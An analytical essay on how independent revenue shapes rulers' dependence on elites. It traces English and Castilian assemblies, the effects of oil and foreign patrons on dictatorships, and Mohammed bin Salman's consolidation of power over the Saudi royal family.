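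### What Parliament gained after 1688

Parliament made William and his wife Mary joint monarchs and secured its control over new taxes. North and Weingast emphasize that it also soon gained the right to check how the government spent money, and that it limited the crown's independent revenue. In 1690, for example, it granted the customs duties for only four years.

In North and Weingast's account, this settlement lasted for two reasons. Later kings knew that their opponents had already dethroned Charles and James. Parliament also agreed to provide enough revenue, so William could fight a major war against France without breaking the rules.

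The government could then borrow far more. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the government created the Bank of England, which could not lend to the crown without Parliament's consent. If the government stopped paying interest to the Bank, it would endanger its own ability to borrow.

| Year | Government spending | Government debt | Interest on selected long-term loans |
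|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.0 million | Only small short-term loans, at 6–30% |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £5.6 million | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

The war explains why the government wanted to borrow more, but not why lenders eventually charged it less. North and Weingast argue that lenders trusted Parliament to make the government repay them. When Charles II stopped payments on some of his debts in 1672, he owed the lenders concerned more than £1 million. Their argument is plausible, but the change in 1688 did not reassure lenders immediately. The government still paid 14 percent on long-term loans in 1693 and early 1694. North and Weingast also acknowledge that economic conditions helped and that royal finance had improved before the revolution.

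### American silver and the Cortes of Castile

Castile, the largest of the Spanish kingdoms, also had an assembly that voted taxes, the Cortes. By the sixteenth century, its full voting members represented 18 cities. Drelichman and Voth (2008) argue in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain* that American silver helped the crown avoid giving the Cortes more power.

Private mine owners paid the crown a fifth of what they produced. Income from the American colonies, nearly all of it from silver, provided about 15 percent of crown revenue in the third quarter of the sixteenth century and 20 to 25 percent later. It peaked at 29 percent in 1587–1589, slightly more than the share of revenue Norway's government received from oil and gas in the early 2000s.

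Silver therefore never paid most of the crown's bills. Philip II's 1588 Armada against England cost about 10 million ducats, roughly a year's total revenue and more than three years' silver income even at the peak rate. Silver mattered more because it made bankers willing to lend. Drelichman and Voth argue that Genoese bankers would not have lent to Philip merely because the Cortes might later approve new taxes. With silver arriving regularly, they could expect him to repay much of the money from income he controlled.

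Philip could then borrow, start a war and ask the Cortes for taxes afterward. In 1575 he stopped paying his debts and asked the Cortes to triple the value of the sales tax. The cities resisted, and while they negotiated, his unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp, a loyal city in the Low Countries, and the revolt there spread. The Cortes agreed to double the tax but gained no more control over spending. Refusing would have risked a military disaster, and many wealthy people in the cities held government debt that Philip had stopped paying.

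The Cortes bargained more successfully after the Armada's defeat. It attached conditions to new taxes called the *millones*, and a commission controlled largely by the cities was supposed to enforce those conditions. But the commission never managed to stop the crown from diverting the money. From the 1620s, the king gradually filled the commission with his own representatives, and after 1663 the Cortes met only for ceremonies.

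The Cortes won its best terms when silver income was near its peak, and lost influence as silver declined and the crown relied more on taxes. This timing fits poorly with a simple theory in which the crown's strength rose and fell with its silver income. Drelichman and Voth suggest that the institutions that grew up during the silver boom outlasted it.

The crown had also begun to weaken the Cortes before the boom. Ferdinand and Isabella raised money from the Church and royal monopolies in the late fifteenth century. Their grandson Charles I of Spain (Emperor Charles V) defeated a major revolt by the cities in 1521, more than twenty years before the great silver mines opened. In *All that glitters*, Drelichman (2005) blames Spain's later stagnation on a combination of American treasure, growing royal power and the privileges of Spanish society.

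### Strong kings who could compel attendance

Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that attending parliament in thirteenth-century England was an expensive duty and only later became a valued right. Nobles who held land from the king had to attend when he summoned them. He also ordered counties and towns to send representatives with full authority to bind their communities, so people at home could not later reject what their representatives had accepted. Boucoyannis therefore rejects the idea that parliaments began as concessions by weak kings.

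On this view, even Magna Carta does not show that Parliament began as a fiscal bargain. Only two of its 63 articles concerned taxation, and later versions omitted both. By 1400, Parliament had asked kings to reconfirm the charter 40 times, often in return for taxes. It usually granted the taxes, even though kings repeatedly broke their promises.

French assemblies often bargained harder. Some demanded refunds when a threatened war didn't happen, and representatives could claim they had no authority to agree to the king's demands. But the French crown had more trouble taxing its nobles, who therefore had less reason to support a national assembly. Boucoyannis's later book, *Kings as Judges* (2021), links the decline of France's national assembly, the Estates-General, to the nobles' success in securing their tax exemptions.

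English nobles paid heavy taxes, so they had a reason to attend the meetings where the king negotiated them. Taxation alone was too irregular to sustain Parliament, according to *Kings as Judges*, but nobles also came to present petitions and seek justice. Regular meetings then made it easier for them to organize against the king. A strong king who compelled his most powerful subjects to meet could unintentionally help them restrain him or his successors.

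The Cortes may also have been weak because Castile's nobles had largely stopped taking part by the sixteenth century. The cities therefore faced the king without the kingdom's most powerful landowners, and might have struggled to restrain him even if he had had no American silver.

Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining could extend rights once a parliament was well established. The argument therefore weakens Levi's account of how Parliament began more than it weakens North and Weingast's account of what Parliament gained after 1688.

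### Weak states that lacked information

*The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Stasavage 2020) looks at a much wider range of societies and places more weight on the limits on rulers' power. Rulers were more likely to govern with councils in small societies, where people could easily attend meetings. They were also more likely to do so if they didn't know how much their people produced, or if people could leave.

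Suppose a harvest is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60, and people will pay up to 30 percent of it but resist or flee if the ruler demands more. A ruler who doesn't know the size of the harvest can safely demand 18 every year. If he demands 30, he gets it only in good years, for an average of 15. If a council truthfully tells him the size of the harvest, he can collect 30 in good years and 18 in bad ones, for an average of 24. Because the information raises his average revenue by 6 a year, he may give the council some influence in return.

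Rulers could get the same information about what to tax from officials who measured fields and crops, without giving those officials any right to share power. Stasavage argues that rulers in medieval Europe needed consent because they lacked such a bureaucracy, while China's rulers had one. In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) find evidence across many societies that councils were more common where rulers had trouble learning what they could tax.

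Stasavage's weak states and Boucoyannis's strong kings can be reconciled, because a king could be strong enough to make nobles attend his court but have too few officials to assess every farm. *Kings as Judges* notes that England required many ordinary subjects to do judicial work that paid officials did in France. English kings could command extensive service, but they depended on the people who provided it. This dependence became dangerous for Charles I when local officials stopped collecting ship money effectively.

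### How much did money cause?

Charles's reign is some of the clearest evidence that independent revenue mattered. He disliked Parliament throughout, but he ruled without it while he could pay his bills and recalled it when he couldn't. This doesn't show that money alone decided the outcome, because religious conflict helped cause both the Scottish war and Parliament's hostility, and without a standing army Charles had trouble fighting either the Scots or Parliament.

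The comparison with Castile is weaker evidence, because the two kingdoms differed in much more than silver. Drelichman and Voth themselves say that the question of what would have happened without the mines "defies analysis". Robinson and Torvik (2011) point out that Atlantic trade coincided with economic growth in Britain but decline in Spain, and argue that the effect of such opportunities depends on existing institutions. Silver may likewise have increased an advantage that Castile's crown already had over its cities.

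France shows that a king's need for money does not by itself produce a strong parliament. French kings fought expensive wars, yet the Estates-General did not meet between 1614 and 1789. Assemblies in provinces such as Brittany, Burgundy and Languedoc still provided substantial revenue. The king could negotiate with each province separately, so their representatives had no regular national meeting where they could organize against him.

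## Do oil income and foreign backing free dictators from their elites?

Early modern kings used customs duties and silver to depend less on parliaments. A modern dictator may do the same with oil, or with money and soldiers from a foreign government. But he usually has more to fear from his officers and party chiefs than from taxpayers, so oil or foreign backing would free him only if it also let him do without these allies.

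### More money, but a bigger prize

Outside income helps a leader pay for soldiers and officials who answer only to him. It also makes his office more valuable, which gives his allies a stronger reason to take it from him.

Suppose the office is worth 100, a coup has a 30 percent chance of success, and the allies lose 35 by attempting one. They can expect only 30 from a coup, so they leave the leader alone. Then an oil discovery raises the value of the office to 150. The allies can now expect 45 from a coup, which is 10 more than they lose by attempting it.

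The leader could prevent a coup by paying his allies at least 10 more to stay loyal. Or he could spend the money on a palace guard that cuts their chance of success to 20 percent, so that a coup is again worth only 30. He keeps his office either way, but only the guard makes him less dependent on his allies, because if he pays them, they can still rebel when the payments stop. A leader who survives long on oil money may therefore still be sharing power.

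The evidence suggests that oil money usually protects leaders more than it endangers them by making power more worth seizing. Brausmann and Grieg (2023) model a leader and an opposition who both build up arms, with the opposition choosing when to attack. In the model, a resource discovery delays the attack and makes the leader's overthrow less likely. They tested this using the timing of giant oil and gas discoveries, and found that large discoveries reduced an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 percent. For a leader with a 10 percent risk each year, this would raise his chance of lasting another ten years from 35 percent to between 48 and 60 percent.

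Oil also seems to help leaders more than copper, nickel or zinc does, according to research described in the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* (2020). The benefit was strongest more than a decade after a discovery. New fields take years to develop, so this delay suggests that the income itself protects the leader. The prospect of that income, by contrast, should tempt his rivals as soon as they hear of the discovery.

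Giant oil discoveries are useful for this kind of test because nobody can choose exactly when they happen. But their timing isn't completely random, since oil companies may explore more in countries where they expect the government to last.

### Does oil lead to personal rule?

Personalist regimes rely more on income from natural resources than other dictatorships do. *Oil income and the personalization of autocratic politics* (Fails, 2020) considers two explanations. Oil money may let a leader buy support with jobs and contracts, so he doesn't need to build a party or a council. Or a leader who already rules alone may choose to rely on oil because other industries would strengthen his rivals. A textile magnate can spend his profits on a rival's campaign for power, but the leader can fire the manager of a state oil company as soon as he suspects him of disloyalty.

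To separate these explanations, Fails examined whether changes in oil income came before changes in scores for how personalist each regime was. Increases in oil income were associated with later increases in personalism. This supports the first explanation, although the second could also be true. A country's permanent features, such as its geography, can't easily explain the pattern, but another change at about the same time could. For example, a leader who has just defeated his rivals might sign new oil contracts before he takes the visible steps that raise his score.

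Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, find that increases in oil income make a dictatorship less likely to be replaced by another dictatorship, but don't reduce the chance of democratization. For example, colonels become less likely to overthrow a general and set up a regime of their own. The paper also finds that dictatorships spend more on their armed forces as oil income rises, which may deter coups.

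This fits the idea that oil protects dictators against other members of the elite, but the finding is about whole regimes, which can survive a change of leader. Fails's results are more direct evidence that oil shifts power from elites to the leader.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Most of the debate about the "oil curse" concerns whether oil makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that it does, for several reasons. Oil-rich governments can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less of a say. They can also afford more repression. And oil wealth may not bring the changes in education and work that often help people organize politically. Ross's later review, *Politics of the resource curse*, treats oil's effects on democracy, government institutions and violent conflict as separate subjects, each with its own evidence.

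Michael Herb argued in *No Representation without Taxation?* (2005) that researchers were comparing oil states with the wrong countries. Oil makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. Suppose oil directly lowers a country's democracy score by 2 points, but the extra wealth raises it by 1.5. The country would score 2 points lower than an equally rich country without oil, but only half a point lower than it would have scored if it had no oil. Once Herb took this into account, he found little evidence that oil did much harm to democracy.

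Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, cautioned that countries that rely on oil may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate that reliance, and that a government too weak to support other industries may end up relying on oil. They therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, instead of mainly comparing one country with another. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources.

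Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* that two centuries of data can hide a more recent effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and received far more of the money. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980. If they are right, how much oil income the government controls matters more than simply having oil in the ground. Their reply makes it hard to dismiss the oil curse using long-run averages, but it also means the evidence for the curse comes from only a few decades.

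Neither side's results settle whether oil weakens elites within a dictatorship. If a junta of five generals gives way to rule by one of them, elites lose a great deal of power, but the country's democracy score may hardly change. Oil could help cause such a shift even if Haber and Menaldo are right about democracy.

Fails notes that personalist regimes are less likely to democratize successfully, so oil might hinder democracy by first making leaders stronger. The last step of this argument is weak because Wright and colleagues find no effect of oil on democratization.

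### Single exports and the end of the Cold War

Boix and Svolik examine a wider set of exports and a different outcome, the creation of a legislature. The leader's allies should be better able to demand a legislature in an economy with many industries, because more of them can have their own wealth. If nearly all of a country's export income comes from one mine or one crop, the leader can more easily control that income himself.

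The results fit this prediction. In a given year, a dictator had about a 1 in 7 chance of creating a legislature if the economy was diversified, but only about a 1 in 25 chance if it depended on a single export. At those rates, about 79 percent of dictators in diversified economies would create a legislature within ten years, compared with 34 percent in single-export economies.

Boix and Svolik's measure of oil exports, however, was mostly not statistically significant. This weakens the case that oil has a special effect, but it doesn't directly contradict Fails, because a leader can create a legislature and still put his relatives in charge of the security police. Export concentration may also capture much of oil's effect, since many oil states export little else.

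The end of the Cold War provides a test of how foreign support affects power-sharing, because many dictators lost much of the help they had received from the United States or the Soviet Union. In single-export economies, the yearly chance of creating a legislature rose from 4.2 to 8.8 percent after it ended. Under Boix and Svolik's theory, this would be because leaders had lost power relative to their allies.

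But after 1989 many donors also began to press the governments they funded to hold multiparty elections, and a dictator could create a legislature to satisfy them even if his generals were no stronger than before. The rise is therefore better evidence that foreign support affects institutions than that losing it restored the elites' threat to remove the leader.

### Who receives the money from abroad

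Governments receive aid, like oil income, without having to bargain with domestic elites. Foreign direct investment, in which companies from abroad buy or build businesses, works differently. Investors want protection from arbitrary decisions, and they often need local partners, who can become richer and more independent of the leader.

A 2025 study compared aid from 1960 to 2010 with foreign investment from 1970 to 2010. It examined how each leader's score on the personalization index, which is built from eight signs of a leader's power, changed as these inflows changed. The hypothesis was that aid would strengthen leaders and investment would restrain them.

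Total aid had no clear relationship with the index. Economic aid during the Cold War went with more personal rule, but a large increase (one standard deviation) went with a rise of only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. An equally large increase in foreign investment went with a fall of 0.012. This small effect almost disappeared when the authors left out a single leader, Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire.

| One-standard-deviation increase in | Outcome | Change in yearly probability |
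|---|---|---|
| Aid | The leader has a paramilitary force outside the army | +3.7 percentage points |
| Foreign investment | He purges officers | −3.0 points |
| Foreign investment | He controls military promotions | −2.6 points |

The aid result is consistent with leaders spending some of the money on armed men who can replace unreliable officers. The same study found that leaders who received more aid were less likely to create a party, perhaps because they had less need of civilian supporters to balance the army.

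Egypt shows how investment might have the opposite effect. Under Hosni Mubarak, who took power in 1981, military leaders formed partnerships with foreign companies and private firms. The army gained its own income and kept control of its internal organization. Mubarak fell in 2011, when the army declined to save him from mass protests.

The authors tested eight signs for each kind of income, so one or two significant results could be due to chance. The study gives little support to the idea that any money from abroad will concentrate power. A leader may have less freedom to use aid than oil income, because donors can attach conditions to aid or stop it, and much of it pays for particular projects.

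### When a foreign patron replaces domestic allies

A foreign patron can also protect a leader directly. In February 1964, Gabonese officers in the capital overthrew President Léon M'ba, but French paratroopers restored him within about two days. In terms of Boix and Svolik's model, France supplied power that M'ba would otherwise have needed from allies at home.

Outside protection can also make it safer for a leader to weaken his own army. Andrew Boutton (2019) links defense alliances to coup-proofing, which includes measures such as splitting up the armed forces to make it harder for officers to seize power. These measures can make an army worse at fighting, but that matters less to a ruler who expects a stronger country to defend him.

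A foreign patron's help early in a reign may affect whom the ruler later includes in his coalition. *Between Foreign Patrons and Domestic Coalitions* compares Kuwait, Tunisia, Jordan, Bahrain, Iran and Iraq, and argues that rulers whose patrons helped them crush early opponents could build narrower coalitions. Iran's shah, for example, regained control in 1953 with American and British help against his prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. He then ruled with few domestic constraints until the revolution of 1979.

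However, foreign support does not always make a regime safer. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) uses data on all authoritarian regimes that had a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010. Sponsorship by the United States, Britain or France was not associated with longer survival, but Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse.

Casey attributes the difference to what the sponsors did with their clients' armies. The Soviet Union imposed effective methods of preventing coups, such as placing political officers and informers in military units. An officer who wanted to plot could not easily tell which of his colleagues would report him. The United States, by contrast, encouraged its clients to build strong armies with some independence from the ruler, and some of these armies later overthrew their rulers. In South Vietnam, generals trained and equipped with American help killed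 President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963, after US officials had let them know that the United States would not try to stop a coup. Casey developed the argument further in *Up in Arms*, the book discussed in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024).

One weakness of this comparison is that sponsors choose their clients. If Western governments often helped rulers who were already in danger, the survival figures may understate how much their support helped. The Soviet Union may also have had more clients with disciplined ruling parties. But the Vietnamese case shows that aid, like a power-sharing deal, can strengthen the people a leader fears.

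Governments also cooperate through smaller agreements, including nearly a thousand bilateral defense cooperation agreements now in force, many of them between countries with no common enemy, such as Indonesia and Sweden. *Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (2026) examines how these agreements affect relations between governments and their armed forces. Regular contact with foreign forces might help a leader monitor his officers, but it could also give the officers contacts and resources of their own.

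A foreign patron can protect a regime without protecting its leader. Soviet methods kept armies under the control of ruling parties, which reduced the leader's risk of a military coup. But senior party members could still turn on him, and the Soviet Union became another ally that could remove him. In East Germany, Erich Honecker replaced Walter Ulbricht as party leader in 1971 with Moscow's support. In Afghanistan, Soviet troops killed the leader, Hafizullah Amin, in December 1979 and installed a rival from his own party.

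A patron may also stop paying. Mohammad Najibullah, Afghanistan's last communist leader, stayed in power for three years after Soviet troops left in 1989, partly by using Soviet money and supplies to keep militia commanders loyal. The aid ended around the time the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. Within a few months, Abdul Rashid Dostum, one of Najibullah's most important commanders, changed sides, and Najibullah lost power in April 1992.

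## How did Saudi family rule give way to Mohammed bin Salman?

Saudi kings have had oil income and American protection since the 1940s, but for decades they could not govern without their brothers. Between 2015 and 2017, a young prince, Mohammed bin Salman, took over the ministries and armed forces that had made royal relatives dangerous to the king. His father, Salman, is still king, but Mohammed bin Salman governs in practice, so this section treats him as the leader.

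### A state divided among brothers

The kingdom's founder, Abdulaziz ibn Saud, died in 1953. He had more than 40 sons, six of whom have since been king. The throne normally went to the eldest surviving brother, unless the leading princes considered him incompetent or unacceptable.

The brothers also divided the government. Hertog traces this in *Shaping the Saudi state*, using diplomatic archives and interviews. Oil income rose from $10.4 million in 1946 to $56.7 million in 1950, and no party, union or merchants' group was strong enough to influence how the family spent it. Princes therefore created and redrew ministries to suit their rivalries. In 1953, two of them quarreled so badly over aviation that the country seemed likely to end up with two government airlines.

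A more lasting division came out of a power struggle in the early 1960s. In 1962, Prince Fahd received the Interior Ministry and Prince Sultan the Defense Ministry. In 1963, Prince Abdullah took command of the National Guard, a force separate from the regular army. Sultan kept his ministry until he died in 2011, and Abdullah kept the Guard until 2010, five years after he became king. These princes commanded armed men as well as handing out contracts and jobs. A king who cheated one of them risked a fight, so the arrangement was power-sharing and not merely a transfer of spoils.

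Michael Herb, in *All in the Family* (1999), calls the arrangement "dynastic monarchy". Relatives could help a ruler keep his throne or help someone else take it, so rulers gave them high offices in return for their cooperation. The family then held so many key posts that outsiders could hardly overthrow it. Herb contrasts the Gulf monarchies, which have survived, with seven monarchies whose kings tried to balance armies, parties and parliaments instead. Five of the seven fell, in Egypt, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Afghanistan.

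Oman fits the theory poorly because Sultan Qaboos survived without filling the state with his relatives. Allen McDuffee's review of the book suggests oil money explains Oman better. Herb also finds fully developed dynastic monarchy only in oil-rich countries. Oil paid for the offices that the princes divided among themselves, so in Saudi Arabia it supported power-sharing long before it supported one-man rule.

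### How the family removed a king

The founder's eldest surviving son, Saud, became king in 1953 and soon tried to shift power from his brothers to his own sons. He took control of the Royal Guard away from the Defense Ministry and gave it to one son. In 1955, he gave another son command of the new National Guard.

Saud's brothers challenged him repeatedly. In 1958, senior princes made Saud hand executive power to his half-brother Faisal. Saud regained control in 1960, but Faisal returned in 1962. That October, clerics and many princes urged Faisal to take the throne, according to Country Studies' *The Reigns of Saud and Faisal*. He refused because he had promised their father that he would support Saud. In 1963, while Saud was abroad for medical treatment, Faisal replaced Saud's loyalists in key positions, as History Today's *A new king in Saudi Arabia* recounts.

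The family deposed Saud in November 1964. Mann (2013), in *King Without a Kingdom*, reports from American, British and Israeli archives that 72 princes signed the order and 12 religious leaders approved it. Saud resisted at first and armed his sons and guards. When Saudi intelligence heard that his supporters were planning a coup, the National Guard stormed his palace. Eleven of his sons had pledged allegiance to Faisal by the end of the month, and Saud did so in January 1965.

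Mann thinks Faisal could not have become king without the clerics. Hertog gives the clerics less weight because they consistently deferred to the princes, and stresses that Faisal had built the larger alliance within the family. In both accounts, allies posed a credible threat. By 1964, Faisal's supporters ran the Interior Ministry, the Defense Ministry and the National Guard, so they could enforce the order they had signed.

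### The Allegiance Council

King Faisal was a strong ruler, but after a nephew assassinated him in 1975, a dozen or more senior princes made the most important decisions by consensus. These princes grew old together, and Abdullah was about 80 when he became king in 2005. The family had no agreed way to pass the throne to the founder's grandsons.

In 2006 Abdullah created the Allegiance Council to regulate the choice of an heir. Until then, according to Saudipedia's *What Is the Succession Commission Law?*, the king had appointed and dismissed the crown prince by royal order. Saudi Arabia's *Succession Commission Law* (2006) gave seats to the founder's surviving sons and to one son of each of their brothers who had died, declined a seat or become incapacitated. The king could also add one of his own sons and one of the crown prince's.

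Under the law, a new king proposes up to three candidates for crown prince. The council can reject them all and name its own. If the king objects, the members choose between his candidate and theirs by secret ballot. The council can also have doctors examine a king who seems too ill to rule, and if they find that he will not recover, it must call for allegiance to the crown prince.

On paper, this gave princes a way to act together without exposing those who opposed the king. But the council needs the king's consent to meet, and he fills its vacant seats. The law also describes how to choose a crown prince but not how to dismiss one. Kings still settled the succession by decree, and the council had no troops.

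### The steps, and what is known about them

Salman became king in January 2015, at the age of 79. His son was 29.

| Date | What Mohammed bin Salman gained |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | The Defense Ministry, the Royal Court and a new council that controlled the economic ministries |
| Spring 2015 | Control of the state oil company, Aramco, and of the Public Investment Fund, the state's investment fund |
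| April 2015 | The post of deputy crown prince |
| June–July 2017 | The post of crown prince, the council that oversees the security ministries, and a new security agency under the Royal Court |
| November 2017 | The National Guard, through a loyal commander |
| March 2020 | No new post, but the detention of two senior princes who might have replaced him |
| September 2022 | The post of prime minister |

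*A Fourth Saudi State* (Steinberg 2026) describes the steps from family rule to Mohammed bin Salman's rule, up to 2020, and usually notes which parts rest on unconfirmed reports. The decrees and appointments are public, but accounts of events inside the palaces are much less certain.

In April 2015, King Salman removed his half-brother Muqrin as crown prince and promoted a nephew, Interior Minister Mohammed bin Nayef. Muqrin was the last senior official left from King Abdullah's reign. The Royal Court said he had asked to step down, according to DW's *Saudi King Salman dismisses crown prince* (2015), but nobody outside the family can check how willingly he left.

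In June 2017, Mohammed bin Salman replaced Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince. According to the royal decree, cited in Arab News' *Mohammed bin Naif pledges allegiance to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2017), 31 of the Allegiance Council's 34 members approved. The council's records are secret, so the number can't be verified. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Allegiance Council gives Prince Mohammed bin Salman vote of confidence* reported that the three opponents were believed to have voted no mostly as a matter of protocol.

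In Steinberg's very different account, a follower of Mohammed bin Salman threatened Mohammed bin Nayef in the king's palace in Mecca and told him to resign. Guards reportedly held him overnight without his medicine for diabetes and high blood pressure. The next morning he pledged allegiance to his cousin on camera. The footage is public, but the events of the night before are known mainly through unnamed sources, and Saudi officials have denied them.

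The change in control of the police and intelligence services is much better documented. King Salman gave the Interior Ministry to a young nephew of Mohammed bin Nayef, so that branch of the family kept the title. But the king moved the ministry's special forces, domestic intelligence and counterterrorism work to a new Presidency for State Security, which answered to the Royal Court. The new minister therefore had far less power to protect his relatives.

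Only the National Guard, commanded by the late King Abdullah's son Mitab bin Abdullah, remained outside the crown prince's control. In early November 2017, the king dismissed Mitab, and security forces detained him with about a dozen other princes and around 200 businessmen, officials and officers. They held many of the detainees in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh.

The government called this a campaign against corruption. Detainees had to hand over money and property before they could leave, and Mitab reportedly paid $1 billion. Witnesses described torture, and one detainee died. Mohammed bin Salman claimed that the state had recovered about $100 billion. Some detainees may well have been corrupt, but corruption alone doesn't explain why the campaign coincided with a change of command in the Guard.

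The arrests of March 2020 are the hardest to interpret. The authorities detained Mohammed bin Nayef again, along with Prince Ahmad, King Salman's younger full brother. Some sources say the government accused them of planning a coup, while others say they had only criticized the crown prince within the family. Unnamed sources have also told reporters that Ahmad was one of the three council members who voted no in 2017. Steinberg writes that neither man has appeared in public since the arrests.

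Saudi kings had usually been their own prime ministers since Faisal combined the two offices in 1964. King Salman gave the premiership to his son Mohammed in 2022, and in August 2026 he renewed the cabinet under Mohammed by decree for another four years. All the ministers kept their posts, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). In November 2026, Arab News' *Saudi crown prince, Bahrain’s king discuss ties and regional security* (2026) still described Mohammed as crown prince.

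### Why the other princes did not stop him

In 2009, three sons of the kingdom's founder each ran one of the three main armed forces, as they had for more than thirty years. Their deaths explain much of the shift from family rule to Mohammed bin Salman.

| Force | In charge in 2009 | January 2015 | End of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Ministry | Sultan | Mohammed bin Salman | Mohammed bin Salman |
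| Interior Ministry | Nayef | Mohammed bin Nayef | A nephew of Mohammed bin Nayef, without the special forces or domestic intelligence |
| National Guard | King Abdullah | Mitab bin Abdullah | A follower of Mohammed bin Salman |

Sultan died in 2011, Nayef in 2012 and Abdullah in January 2015. King Saud had faced several brothers in their prime who each controlled part of the state, but Mohammed bin Salman had to overcome only two relatives with large forces, both younger men who had inherited their positions from their fathers.

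Other Gulf ruling families have also generally been shifting from brothers and cousins toward sons as heirs, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI). Younger rulers were bound to replace an old generation eventually, so the Saudi change did not depend only on one prince's ambition. But a younger heir could still have shared control of the armed forces with his cousins, as his uncles had done with each other.

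The king's support was probably just as important. Each of Mohammed bin Salman's promotions was made by royal decree, so an officer who resisted would have been disobeying the king as well as an ambitious prince. King Salman's own role is hard to judge. Many reports say that he had suffered at least one stroke and had dementia when he took the throne, and Steinberg finds little evidence for claims that he stepped in at critical moments. It is clear only that he signed the decrees and never reversed them.

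A king's support alone would not have been enough for Mohammed bin Salman. King Saud had also promoted his sons, but his brothers were able to undo those appointments. By 2017, the princes who might have undone Salman's appointments had lost the strongest members of their generation.

Rivalry between branches then allowed Mohammed bin Salman to deal with his relatives separately. Mohammed bin Nayef, who had the strongest police force, gained from the first break with the old order because Muqrin's removal made him crown prince. He and Mohammed bin Salman both came from the "Sudairi Seven", a group of full brothers and their sons who had long cooperated against the rest of the family. Mitab belonged to a rival branch. When Mohammed bin Nayef was removed, Mitab lost the only other prince who might have helped him resist. Less than five months later, he also lost control of the National Guard.

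This sequence resembles the way Stalin removed his partners, but there is much less evidence of what the Saudi princes were thinking. They may have hoped to gain from a relative's fall, each may have left it to someone else to resist, or they may have feared a war among themselves. Shihabi argues in *The Saudi Succession and the Sociocultural-Religious Reforms of Mohammed bin Salman* that the old system had no way to settle competition between powerful princes and that civil conflict was possible. Shihabi is sympathetic to the crown prince, but the argument plausibly explains why even princes who disliked him might have accepted a clear winner.

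Mohammed bin Salman's rivals had more than two years of warning, so the speed of his moves mattered less than it might seem. He did strike quickly on the two decisive occasions, which gave his targets little time to call on their men. But after the April 2015 reshuffle, the journalist Jamal Khashoggi had told a reporter, in an article published by Dawn, that the king no longer had to call the whole family together before sending troops to Yemen. By 2016, according to Steinberg, Saudis were discussing when, not whether, Mohammed bin Salman would become crown prince.

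Mohammed bin Salman's rise fits Sudduth's account of purges better than Svolik's account of power grabs that allies can't see clearly, because the princes could see what was happening but were already too weak or divided to respond. Unlike the elites in Sudduth's model, however, they had little reason to expect that waiting would make them stronger.

The clergy had also become less useful to a prince who wanted to resist. In April 2016, the government took away the religious police's power to pursue and arrest people. In September 2017, between the falls of Mohammed bin Nayef and Mitab, the authorities arrested several popular preachers, including Salman al-Auda, who had 14 million Twitter followers. Most of them were outside the official religious establishment that had approved Saud's removal, but after the arrests a senior cleric would have needed much more courage to endorse a rival.

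Foreign support is a less convincing explanation. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft (2020) argues that the crown prince turned an old alliance between two states into a personal relationship with President Donald Trump and his son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Trump publicly backed the arrests of November 2017, which may have discouraged princes who hoped for American help, especially since Mohammed bin Nayef had been Washington's main partner against al-Qaeda. But there is no good evidence that a different American position would have led any Saudi unit to side with Mohammed bin Nayef.

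Khashoggi's murder partly tested whether foreign pressure could make Mohammed bin Salman share power with his relatives. Saudi agents killed Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018, and US intelligence agencies concluded that Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill him, which the prince denies. With foreign governments outraged, RANE's *Will Khashoggi's Killing Force Mohammed bin Salman to Cede Some Control* (2018) suggested that he might have to give his relatives some power. Instead, he had two of the most senior princes arrested in 2020 and became prime minister in 2022. Foreign pressure did little to help his relatives, who no longer commanded any troops.

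### Less oil money, but more control of it

The Saudi ruler broke with his family when oil income was falling. The price of oil fell from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to below $50 in January 2015, the month Salman became king, and it was below $30 a year later. This is the opposite of what a simple revenue theory would predict, and it makes Saudi Arabia an awkward case for Fails's finding that personalism tends to increase after oil income rises.

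Control over oil money may matter more than the amount. Suppose oil brings in 100 units, and the king's branch of the family controls 30 while the other branches control 70. If income falls to 60 but the king's branch takes control of 45, it has 50% more money than before, while its rivals have almost 80% less. The timing fits this explanation, since Mohammed bin Salman gained control of Aramco and the Public Investment Fund in the spring of 2015, two years before he moved against Mohammed bin Nayef.

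The slump in oil prices may also have helped Mohammed bin Salman by giving him a reason to take over economic policy. He could present central control as necessary for cutting spending and for "Vision 2030", the program he announced in April 2016 to reduce the country's dependence on oil. The government still had more than $700 billion in foreign reserves when prices fell, so it could keep paying soldiers and officials for years.

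In September 2016 the government canceled some of those employees' allowances. The 2017 decrees that made Mohammed bin Salman crown prince also restored the bonuses and benefits of civilian and military staff, according to The National's *Saudi royal decrees announcing Prince Mohammed Bin Salman*. This is some of the clearest public evidence that he used state money to win support at a critical moment. It is not known whether he offered money to individual princes or commanders, or how much.

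The Public Investment Fund has since become far more important. It had about $150 billion in 2015 and now claims more than $900 billion. Steinberg reports that the crown prince and a few close associates control it exclusively, and argues that it would give him money to protect his rule even in a domestic crisis. Most of this growth came after he had defeated his main rivals, so the fund helps explain why he would be hard to remove today more than how he rose.

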